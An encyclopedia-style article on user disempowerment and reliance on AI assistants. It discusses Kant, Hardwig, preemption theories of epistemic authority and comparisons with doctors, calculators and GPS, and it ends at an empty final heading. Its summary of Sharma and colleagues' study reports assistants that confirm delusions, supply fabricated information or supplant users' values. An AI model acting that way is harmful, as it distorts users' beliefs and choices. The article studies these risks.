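# User disempowerment and legitimate reliance on AI assistants

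## Reliance, deference and disempowerment

User disempowerment is a term from AI safety research for cases in which using an AI assistant leaves people with less control over their own beliefs, judgments or actions. Legitimate reliance, by contrast, is the ordinary and mostly sensible habit of acting on what a source supplies. People relied on doctors, almanacs and accountants long before chatbots existed, and most were better off for it. It is hard to say when relying on an assistant is like relying on a good doctor and when it weakens the user's judgment.

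An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and answers questions, writes text or carries out tasks for the user. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because many assistants now act as well as talk, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) centres its definition on planning and carrying out actions for a user.

Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm, counted a billion monthly users of the ChatGPT app by June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). OpenAI sorts a million consumer ChatGPT requests a month by topic. In September 2026, practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness) was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

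### Facts, advice and decisions

*Reliance* is acting or forming beliefs based on what a source supplies, without redoing the work oneself. *Deference* is letting a source's judgment replace one's own, and *delegation* is handing a task or decision to another party. A traveller who takes a departure time from an assistant relies on it. If she remembers the train leaving at nine but sets her alarm for an eight o'clock train because the assistant gave that time, she defers to it. If she has it buy the ticket, she delegates. *Autonomy* is governing one's life by one's own judgments and values. In principle, a person can rely, defer and delegate often without losing any autonomy.

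The risks of deferring to an AI assistant depend on the kind of question. If someone has a low iron reading, what the reading indicates is a matter of fact and does not depend on what they want. Whether to take tablets or change their diet depends on both the facts and their preferences, so an assistant can get every fact right and still steer them toward something they would not have chosen. If the assistant then orders the tablets, it is acting for them as well as advising them.

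Usage data only partly match these distinctions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) separates "asking", where a user seeks information or clarification, from "doing", where the user wants an output or a finished task, so facts and advice both fall under "asking". Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) separates the two by counting only conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, and excluding requests for objective information. About 6% of some 639,000 conversations qualified. Of those, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

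*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority to execute a task, and notes that AI agents work from vague, under-specified instructions, so a user hands over more discretion than the request itself would suggest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that delegating well requires transferring responsibility and accountability along with authority, and giving both parties clear roles and boundaries. Keeping a veto does not meet all of these conditions. Having the final choice over an AI-written text does not give a user control over the action the text performs, a point that *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes about assistants generally. Someone who presses "send" has decided to send the message, but the assistant may still have determined its tone, its argument and what it leaves out.

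### Kant's wards and Hardwig's laymen

Immanuel Kant's *What is Enlightenment?* (1784) is a classic source of suspicion about deference. It defines enlightenment as release from "self-incurred tutelage", where tutelage is the inability to use one's understanding without direction from another. Tutelage is self-incurred when people have enough reason and lack only the courage to use it. Kant's examples are relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for decisions about diet. "I need not think, if I can only pay," he wrote. These examples correspond fairly well to deference about facts, values and conduct.

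Kant also argued that guardians prolong tutelage by exaggerating the danger of walking alone, which keeps their charges timid, when a few falls would teach them to walk. Eventually the ward grows fond of his condition and really cannot use his own reason, because nobody ever let him try. On this account, the physician's diet may be excellent and still leave the patient worse off, because part of the damage is to his ability to reason for himself.

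Two centuries later, the philosopher John Hardwig argued nearly the reverse in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He began with things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He did have reason to think that other people had done the necessary inquiry. He expressed this with a layman B, an expert A and a proposition p: B has good grounds for thinking that A has good grounds for p. B's reasons are odd because they are not evidence for p. Learning that A has looked into p does not strengthen the case for it, and the chain of testimony has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig nonetheless held that B's belief is rational, even if B could never carry out, assess or understand the inquiry. Otherwise, he argued, a very large share of beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational,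 and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

The same holds among experts. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. No single person or university could have performed the experiment it reports, and many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained.

He criticized Kant's maxim "think for oneself" as a romantic ideal. A person who followed it everywhere would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". People can be independent only in some areas, though they can choose which. A patient facing conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, even after he has "read up some".

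Hardwig holds that a layman may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter more coming from laymen than from peers, because peers can test the argument itself. Where the best experts disagree, the layman should suspend belief or admit that he is choosing on nonrational grounds, and where he cannot find out who the experts are, he cannot rationally defer. These conditions are demanding for AI assistants. Hardwig's experts earn that status through sustained inquiry, so a user needs some reason to think that inquiry of that kind supports the assistant's answer.

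Hardwig and Kant disagree less than they first appear to. Hardwig restricted his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, while Kant wrote that he had placed the main point of enlightenment chiefly in matters of religion. Hardwig has the stronger case on Kant's example of relying on a book for understanding. His argument doesn't extend to Kant's pastor, since it gives no reason to let someone else act as my conscience. Kant's physician, who decides a patient's diet, falls between the two because evidence can show which diet lowers blood pressure but not whether lower blood pressure is worth giving up wine.

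Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, start from Kant and arrive at a compromise. They treat epistemic autonomy, meaning autonomy in what one believes, as a matter of degree. Working things out for oneself adds to it, and so does trusting others with good reason. The same writing tool, Grammarly, leaves a nine-year-old with minimal autonomy and a professional editor with a high degree of it, because the editor brings competences of her own. (Defenders of relational autonomy go further and hold that autonomy itself depends on relationships with other people.)

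How users feel about their reliance does not settle whether it disempowers them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, found that people consistently linked sustained use to gains in their own agency, and that these perceived gains often outweighed worries about accuracy. These users may be right that they gained agency, but people can also grow fond of dependence, as Kant observed of those who let guardians think for them.

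### A definition and a measurement

In January 2026 Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offered a definition that researchers could apply to real conversations. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, whose assistant they studied. On their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the degree that any of three things is true:

1. what the person believes about the world is false;
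2. the value judgments the person makes do not reflect values they really hold;
3. what the person does is out of line with those values.

A conversation with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone along any of these axes. "Situational" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner has fewer options than a millionaire, but either can see their situation clearly and act on their own values, or fail to. Values here are lasting principles that guide a person across situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

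Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or the person might have the facts right and care about the forest, but be pressured during the conversation, without noticing, to rank economic need above it. Or the person might know the facts and keep their own values but, short of time, ask the assistant to draft a public comment, which misstates their position. The first two errors would still count if they pushed the person toward saving the forest, because the definition concerns whose judgment decides, not which outcome they choose.

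It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. They explain the term with the example of a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own health. That alone creates the potential for disempowerment, which becomes actual only if what the doctor does departs from what the patient considers to be in their best interest. The medical profession accepts this potential and tries to limit it through ethical training and principles such as patient autonomy.

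The data were 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion, and software then grouped similar cases into summaries so that researchers did not have to read private chats. In its own account of the study, Anthropic gives approximate frequencies:

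| Potential for distorting | What "severe" means | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically outsources moral judgment | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user outsources many decisions across areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Even at these low rates, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users tended to rate the flagged conversations above average, though some who had acted on them expressed regret.

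The severe rates deserve some caution. The researchers checked the ratings against human labels and report that over 95% fell within one level of the human's. On a four-level scale, a moderate case rated as severe would meet that standard, but the severe rates depend on telling the two apart. The study also looked at each conversation in isolation. Severe action distortion requires a user to hand over decisions across many areas of life, which a single conversation will rarely show. This may partly explain why action distortion is the most common category at the moderate level but the rarest at the severe level. The severe rates also don't measure harm. The researchers found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets following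 advice may never come back to say so.

### Three contested choices

Sharma and colleagues state that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. The person whose forest comment went wrong was therefore disempowered, even though they could have written a faithful one. The definition also implies that somebody who could no longer write such a comment, but whose assistant always gets it right, is not disempowered. Kant would object that this person is a ward with a competent guardian. A practical worry is that an outcome wholly dependent on the assistant lasts only as long as the assistant stays available and good. Sharma and colleagues are not fully consistent about their definition, since they write elsewhere in the same discussion that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond".

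They also deny that deference is disempowering in itself. Children defer to parents, adults sometimes enter relationships in which they cede authority, and treating doctors as authorities is common and appropriate. In their view, deference is disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or misaligned actions. This is close to Hardwig's view, at least about facts. The rating scales, however, are less neutral than the definition. The scale for beliefs measures whether the assistant is accurate and corrects mistakes. The scales for values and actions mostly measure how much the user hands over, so a person who regularly asks an assistant for moral verdicts scores as at risk even if they would have reached every verdict alone. This reflects the paper's position that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its own risks disempowering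 the user "however well-intentioned". Kant's pastor would be disempowering by this standard, though his physician might not be.

*Deskilling* is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because something else does the work. Sharma and colleagues hold that it disempowers people only when the lost skill is integral to perceiving accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on those values. On their view, a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains satellite positioning has lost a skill but no power. That seems right for the navigator, but they don't list which skills are integral. Checking a source and noticing that an answer makes no sense seem like strong candidates, while mental arithmetic is harder to classify. Whether people lose such skills by using assistants is an empirical question.

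### Four cases

A programmer has worked with an AI assistant for so long that she no longer writes code unaided. Her software runs and she enjoys her job more than she used to, so a definition of disempowerment based on outcomes gives little reason to call her disempowered.

A patient gives an AI assistant his blood test results and follows its interpretation without seeing a doctor. He cannot check that interpretation, but he could not have checked a doctor's either.

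Sharma and colleagues found clusters of conversations in which users sent a partner messages that an assistant had scripted. They adopted the exact wording, the emojis and even the number of hours to wait before replying.

The last is a woman with mild dementia who pays her bills and keeps to a budget with an assistant's help. She can't do this alone because of her illness, and without the assistant somebody else would probably be managing her money.

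## Doctors, encyclopedias, calculators and satellite navigation as comparisons

A patient who follows an AI assistant's reading of his blood test relies on it roughly as patients rely on doctors. Someone defending a programmer who no longer writes code without an assistant would more likely compare her to an engineer using a calculator. These comparisons are persuasive because almost everyone accepts relying on doctors and calculators. But people trust doctors and calculators for different reasons, and a comparison helps only if the reasons for trusting the doctor or calculator also apply to the assistant.

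### Doctors

A patient relies on a doctor to judge what is wrong and what to do, and like Hardwig's layman, he usually cannot check that judgment. The rules governing doctors are largely what make this reliance safe. In most countries doctors need a licence, which a regulator can revoke. They owe their patients care and confidentiality, they must normally get consent before treating, and a patient harmed by negligence can sue. These rules protect even patients who could not spot a mistake, because they give doctors reason to be careful with everyone.

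Doctors make mistakes, and patients often learn of them late or never. Many complaints clear up without treatment, so a wrong diagnosis of a passing illness tends to look right. A missed tumour may go unnoticed for a year. A second opinion helps, and so does a follow-up appointment, where the doctor can see whether the treatment has worked.

An assistant's medical judgment may be as good as a doctor's, or better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of where AI has overtaken human experts, cites a system that correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 published cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were exceptionally hard, and the physicians were generalists who could not search the literature or ask a colleague, so the gap in an ordinary clinic is probably much smaller.

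Accuracy would not provide this accountability, however. In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold suggested that makers of AI tools might put responsibility on the user, as software manufacturers usually do in their licences. They also foresaw that where the rules forbid an autonomous system, a company could have a person do the job with the same system's help. That person would then plausibly be responsible for the system's mistakes.

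### Encyclopedias

Readers of an encyclopedia rely on it to store facts and, to some extent, to select them, since an editor decides what belongs on the page. The main safeguard is that everyone reads the same text, so when one reader reports an error, the correction reaches all the others. Anyone can also follow a citation to its source.

In 2005 the journal Nature sent experts pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which, and got back 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept. The worst entry, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, had 19 errors in Wikipedia and eight in Britannica. Britannica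 disputed the results. Nature defended its statement that Wikipedia "comes close", though its figures show about a third more errors in Wikipedia.

More recently, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, checked 700 facts drawn at random from a copy of the English edition. Their AI system flagged 44 as possibly contradicting something elsewhere in Wikipedia, and human checkers confirmed 23, or about 3.3%. That figure is a minimum, since the system will have missed some. It isn't an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct one of the two. Many of the conflicts are small. In a separate collection of conflicts that the same researchers built from Wikipedia's more important articles, over half were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date.

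An encyclopedia page with a wrong date looks just like a page with the right one, so an individual reader seldom notices. But other readers may catch the mistake, and researchers can download the whole text and search it. An assistant writes each answer for one person, and usually nobody else reads it, so a mistake that person misses stays uncorrected. The answer may also change from one day to the next, which is the complaint in the title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact on what it calls the chatbots' "confidence problem".

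### Calculators

*The calculator analogy*, a philosophical paper about AI in education by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, divides tool use into three stages: supplying the input, transforming it, and interpreting the output. A calculator takes over only the second. Friends splitting a restaurant bill still have to know which numbers to add and why they should then divide. Because the calculator's arithmetic is deterministic and thoroughly tested, a wrong answer nearly always comes from what the user typed.

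A rough mental estimate would catch most such mistakes, but people rarely make one. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students six problems and an on-screen calculator programmed to add 15% to the answer on two of them. One problem asked for the age in 1994 of a person born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for that problem, 20 overrode the answer or retyped the calculation. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did. Students who were better with numbers caught more of the errors. In a repeat of the experiment with larger errors, an incentive to do well raised scores overall but did not make students more suspicious.

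The students' trust was reasonable, since calculators do not normally add 15%. Calculators are safe mainly because they are almost never wrong, and the result counts against the common idea that they are safe because their answers are easy to check. If people check an assistant's answers as little as these students checked the calculator's, the assistant would need to be about as reliable as a calculator to be safe, and no assistant is that reliable on open-ended questions.

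The larger worry in the 1970s was that calculators would make pupils forget how to do arithmetic. The standard evidence on this is two meta-analyses, Hembree and Dessart's of 1986, which pooled 79 studies, and Ellington's of 2003, which pooled 54. Voinea and colleagues review both, along with two later ones, and report that average effects on computation, understanding and problem-solving were small to moderate and largely positive. The gains were greatest where teachers had built the curriculum around the calculator. Pupils who learned with calculators but sat tests without them showed little gain and no loss. Hembree and Dessart found an exception in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

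In these classroom studies, schools kept teaching mathematics while pupils used calculators. The studies are good evidence that a calculator need not damage a skill that someone is still teaching, but much weaker evidence about adults who take up a tool on their own and stop practising.

### Satellite navigation

The evidence on satellite navigation comes closer to that situation, because most drivers use it without a teacher or curriculum. Drivers still pick the destination, but they hand over the choice of route and have much less need to watch where they are going. They usually discover mistakes quickly, when they reach a closed road or a turning that isn't there.

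This feedback is incomplete, because a driver who arrives learns that the route worked but not whether another would have been quicker or safer. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, give the example of parts of northern Canada, where the most direct route that GPS gives is rarely the best because it doesn't account for safety. They add that heavy reliance on GPS can be life-threatening for Inuit travellers if the device fails.

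Their own study looked for a decline in navigation skill, which would not cause wrong turns while a driver follows GPS. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, who had to find objects in virtual mazes without any navigation aid. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of the maze, though the correlations were weak, at around −0.2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. About three years later the researchers invited everyone back, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on three of the eleven measures, with a correlation of −0.52 for map drawing.

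The follow-up had only thirteen participants, and the researchers had not planned it when they began. With so many measures, some correlations will turn up by chance, and Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions. They still think GPS probably caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower and so were probably not compensating for a weakness. That argument assumes people can judge their own sense of direction. In one of the mazes, self-ratings had no relation to performance, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then made more errors on part of the test. So drivers with poor spatial memory may have used GPS more without knowing why.

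Several experiments have found that people who follow GPS along a route learn less about that route than people who use a map or find their own way. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) noted in *How is GPS used?* that there was still little research on the lasting effects of using GPS.

### The assistant beside the other four

| | Doctor | Encyclopedia | Calculator | Satellite navigation | AI assistant |
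|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of scope | One profession, often one specialty | Very broad, but reference facts only | Arithmetic | Routes | Almost any question, as well as drafting and carrying out tasks |
| Ease of checking | Hard without a second opinion | Fair, through citations | Easy, though people seldom do it | Easy for arrival, hard for better routes | Anything from trivial to impossible |
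| Visible signs of failure | Often late or absent | Few | Few, unless the answer is absurd | Usually quick | Few, since wrong answers can read as well as right ones |
| Accountability | Licence, legal duties, lawsuits | Publisher, or a public record of edits | Little needed, given its reliability | Driver still answers for the driving | Software terms usually put responsibility on the user |
| Personalisation | High, and includes an examination | None | None | Location and destination | High, but mostly limited to what the user types or shares |
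| What the user hands over | Judgment | Storage | Calculation | Calculation, plus attention to surroundings | Storage, calculation and judgment |

### Whether an assistant is only the next calculator

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". The linguist Rodriguez Louro rejects that description in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (2025). The argument behind the phrase is that earlier fears about new tools proved wrong. Plato objected to writing, and some teachers in the 1970s expected calculators to leave children unable to count without them, but literacy did not make people stupid, and studies of calculator use had favourable results. Margondai and colleagues also point to a meta-analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which using technology was associated with a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though people in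 better health may simply use more technology. On this view, anyone who predicts harm from AI should explain how it differs from earlier tools.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold start from the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that a tool a person constantly relies on, such as a notebook, can be part of that person's mind. They define a *cognitive extender* as something outside the person, closely coupled to their thinking, whose removal takes away all of its positive effect "or more than" that. "More than" covers atrophy, where someone who loses the tool is worse off than if they had never had it. A notebook only stores what its owner writes, while an AI extender carries out cognitive processes itself and can build a model of its user and adapt to them. Hernández-Orallo and Vold worried that users' mental laziness and companies' pursuit of profit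 could lead to designs that do more and more for users without making them more capable.

Margondai and colleagues argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left "the composition of thought" to people, whereas generative AI takes over the composition too. They cite a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Vold in support, but that paper, written before ChatGPT existed, draws a finer distinction. Someone who feeds a whole novel to a translation program has outsourced the work, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold do not count as extending the mind. Someone who knows a little of both languages can let the program handle the easy passages, translate the hard ones themselves and correct its mistakes, and may then translate better than the person or the program would alone. Whether the same program takes over the composing therefore depends largely on how the person uses it.

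Assistants make outsourcing the easier choice. Voinea and colleagues point out that a number from a calculator still needs interpreting, whereas a finished paragraph looks as though the interpreting is done. An assistant can take part in all three of the stages they describe, by reframing the problem, doing the work and explaining what the result means. Its answers also take more effort to check than a calculator's, because a well-formed request can still produce a misleading answer.

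The calculator studies tested a tool that left the framing and interpretation to the pupil, so we can't infer from them that a tool that also does those is harmless. Nor does this difference show that such a tool does harm. Margondai and colleagues themselves call the idea that offloading composition will erode people's abilities a hypothesis, with early and methodologically limited support. People also delegated composition and judgment before AI. Politicians have speechwriters, and patients let doctors reason for them. The biggest change is probably that this help now costs much less. A person who saw a doctor twice a year and never employed a speechwriter can now hand over judgment and composition dozens of times a day, to an assistant without the licence and legal duties that made relying on the doctor reasonable.

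The notebook comparison has another difficulty. In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes things in a notebook and believes what he reads there without checking. Margondai and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an assistant's output so automatically, and that a well-used assistant is therefore something people consult, not part of their minds. That seems right for most users. It is harder to apply to the woman with dementia who budgets with an assistant's help, since she resembles Otto and may not be able to check the output.

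### Which comparison fits which use

The comparison with an encyclopedia fits questions of settled fact, provided that the assistant links to sources the user can open. For some of these questions, an assistant may be a better reference than a search engine. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on tests by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, which used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so knowing that a tool uses AI is not enough to decide whether to trust it. Chatbots may be less useful to someone who wants to know the range of views on a question. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots exposed people to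 a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did.

The calculator comparison fits narrow tasks where the user can recognize a right answer, such as converting units or alphabetizing a list. The satellite navigation comparison fits instructions that the user can soon see working or failing, such as the steps for fixing a printer. Much of a programmer's work is of this kind, because she can see whether her software runs. But a program can run well with a security hole in it, just as a driver can arrive without learning that there was a safer road.

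A doctor is the closest of the four comparisons for advice on health, money or the law, which users cannot easily check, though the comparison mostly shows what an assistant lacks. A patient who asks an assistant about a blood test may get an interpretation as good as a doctor's, but he gets no examination, and probably no follow-up unless he thinks to come back. A ghostwriter would be a closer comparison than any of the four for people who send a partner messages that an assistant wrote.

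It is hard to choose one comparison for a general assistant because a single conversation can involve all of them. Suppose a woman with a new prescription asks how many tablets make up her dose, what the drug is for, and whether she should stop taking it because it makes her dizzy, then requests an email asking her employer for time off. If she had used a calculator, a reference book and a doctor, the change of source would have reminded her that these were different kinds of question. The assistant answers all of them in the same window and much the same tone. She can check the number of tablets herself, and if the assistant got it right, she may be readier to believe its answer about the dizziness, although a correct tablet count is very little evidence that the medical advice is sound.

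## When deferring makes a user more accurate

On some questions an assistant is right more often than the user, and there is a strong argument for adopting its answer even when the user disagrees. Philosophers developed this argument for human authorities before chatbots existed. It supports the simplest test of legitimate reliance, which is whether deferring makes the user right more often.

### The track-record argument

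The argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote mainly about political authority. Suppose a novice sailor makes more mistakes about the weather than the harbour master. If she adopts his forecast every time, her rate of mistakes falls to his. If she adopts it only when it seems right to her, she will still make some of her own mistakes. Raz concluded that reaching the authority's level requires "allowing the authority's judgment to preempt mine altogether" (quoted in Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). *Preemption* here means replacing one's own reasons with the authority's verdict rather than weighing the two together.

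The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea of preemption to belief in a 2012 book, and *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) restates her two main theses. The first is that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for and against it. The second is that someone counts as an authority for a person if she conscientiously judges that believing them, rather than working the matter out herself, makes her more likely either to reach the truth or to form a belief that will survive her own later reflection. Zagzebski does not regard this as giving up autonomy, because a self-governing person who wants true beliefs will see for herself that she should defer.

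An *epistemic authority* is a source substantially better placed than the user to get a given subject right. Jäger points out that someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The source need not be a person. According to a review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so on her account lacking a human mind doesn't disqualify an AI assistant.

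### Working it through with numbers

The argument applies only to questions with right answers, which leaves out many questions about how to live. In an example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 70%. The example assumes that their errors are independent, meaning the user is no more likely to be wrong on questions the assistant gets wrong than on the others.

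| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Assistant wrong** | 7 | 3 |

If an assistant answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 34 of every 100 questions on average. The assistant will be right on 27 of those 34, so the probability that it is right when they disagree is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%.

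A user who always defers gets 90 questions right, against 70 on her own. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she gets 80. If she sides with the assistant on 79% of the disagreements, the share on which it is right, she gets about 86, which is still worse than always deferring. She cannot tell the seven disagreements on which she was right from the 27 on which she was wrong, so whenever she keeps her own answer, it is more likely to be wrong than right.

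This counts only against weighing badly, although it is often taken as an argument against weighing at all. When the two disagree, the assistant's answer favours one side by 9 to 1 and the user's own judgment favours the other by 7 to 3. Multiplying these odds gives 27 to 7 in favour of the assistant's answer. A user who weighs correctly therefore sides with the assistant on all 34 disagreements and gets 90 right, the same as a user who always defers.

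The two users should differ in how confident they are. The user who preempts is 90% confident in every answer. The user who weighs is 79% confident when she and the assistant disagree and about 95% confident when they agree. Both average 90%, but the second user knows which answers are less reliable. Suppose a patient has an assistant's reading of his blood test, and acting on a wrong reading would harm him five times as much as acting on a right one would help. He should act on the reading at 90% confidence but not at 79%, when a visit to the doctor looks like the better choice. If he discards his own impression as soon as he sees the assistant's, he won't know that the chance of error has doubled.

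The assumption that the user and the assistant make independent errors is a strong one. A patient and an assistant may share a popular misconception, or the patient may have formed his opinion from an earlier answer by the same assistant. The next table keeps the two accuracy rates at 90% and 70% and changes only how many of the assistant's errors the user shares.

| Share of the assistant's errors that the user also makes | Chance the assistant is right when they disagree | Chance both are right when they agree |
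|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% |
| 30% (independent errors) | 79% | 95% |
| 75% | 90% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 88% |

The more errors they share, the less their agreement should reassure the user, and the more a disagreement favours the assistant. In the third row, the user's opinion adds no information once she has the assistant's answer, so preemption gives exactly the right confidence. However their errors overlap, the assistant alone is right on 20 more questions in the set than the user alone, so she should side with the assistant when they disagree.

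### When the user knows something the assistant lacks

Deferring on every question may no longer be the most accurate approach if the user can tell which ones the assistant is likely to get wrong. For example, hard exercise in the days before a blood test can raise some of the enzymes that doctors use to look for liver damage. A patient who ran a marathon two days before his test knows something relevant to the result that isn't on the lab report.

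Suppose the assistant's 90% is an average. It is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 70% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the answer depends on something only the user knows. The user is right 95% of the time on that fifth and about 64% of the time on the rest, which keeps his average at 70%. When the two disagree about a question in that fifth, the assistant is right only about 11% of the time. If the user relies on his own judgment there and defers everywhere else, he is right 95% of the time, which is better than the assistant's 90%. Raz's argument treats the authority's accuracy as the upper limit on the user's, but that holds only for a user who cannot tell which questions are exceptions.

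It is easy to overestimate one's ability to tell when one knows better than the assistant. If the user also wrongly believes he has special knowledge on another fifth of the questions, and trusts his own answers there too, his score falls to about 89, slightly worse than if he had always deferred. People who are wrong about a subject are often also wrong about whether they know better.

The patient can usually avoid the gamble by telling the assistant about the marathon. But he has to realise that the marathon matters, and a good doctor would have asked.

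### Objections to preemption

Jäger supports the point about missing information with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński calculated that he should fly a certain leg at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, and climbed into his plane without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but nothing in the story suggests that he had considered his pupil's reasons, and Jäger sees no general justification for assuming that authorities have done so.

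Thomas Grundmann and Jan Constantin, who defend preemption, think the assumption is usually safe. In *Epistemic Authority*, they argue that learning an authority's view typically gives a layperson reason to believe that it rests on a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence, so he should stop relying on that evidence directly. They allow an exception when the layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks on a clear night and sees nothing, he may weigh what he saw. They say the question has then left the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger replies that by this logic the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson saw the comet, which is absurd.

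Katherine Dormandy objects to preemption in cases where the user and the authority agree. A user who already has a good reason for a belief, and then learns that an authority shares the belief, has two reasons for it. As Jäger reports her argument, both reasons together make the belief more probable than the authority's word alone does, yet under preemption the user must stop using her own. Defenders of preemption answer that if the authority has already taken her reason into account, using it again counts it twice. Judging by the second table, each side seems to be right about different cases. If the user's errors are independent of the authority's, agreement raises the chance of being right from 90% to 95%, as Dormandy would expect. If the user also makes three-quarters of the authority's errors, agreement doesn't raise it at all.

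Jennifer Lackey argued in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that no general policy is right, neither always replacing one's own reasons with an authority's (preemption) nor always adding the authority's reasons to one's own. She also argues that someone raised among white supremacists will conscientiously judge their leaders to be the most likely source of truth, and that preemption then leaves him no resources for correcting the beliefs he takes from them. Jäger notes that this objection fails if an authority must actually be better placed to know the truth, since the leaders are not. This defends the definition of authority but does little to help the person inside the community, who cannot tell that the leaders don't meet it. Lackey's later *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* examines experts who exploit the deference they receive, a problem that depends on a source's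 motives as well as its accuracy.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* addresses another difficult case, in which an expert's claim strikes a layperson as outrageous. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. According to Jäger, Grundmann answers that the layperson can still use reasons from outside the expert's subject. Other experts may disagree, the claim may contain a logical mistake, or it may imply something false in another field. A patient could apply these checks to an assistant's reading of his blood test without knowing any haematology.

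Jäger's other objection is that people want more than accuracy from authorities. In his earlier *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he argues against the idea that the rational response to an authority is simply to replace one's own reasons with its verdict. He proposes a "Socratic" kind of authority, who helps people see how their own reasons fit together. A teacher, for example, doesn't usually want pupils to drop their reasoning and copy the answer. Lackey's preferred picture of an expert as an adviser rather than an authority is similar in spirit, although *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of authority designed to escape her criticisms. Jäger's objection is stronger for a student than for a patient who only wants to know whether his result is dangerous.

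### Lange's rival account

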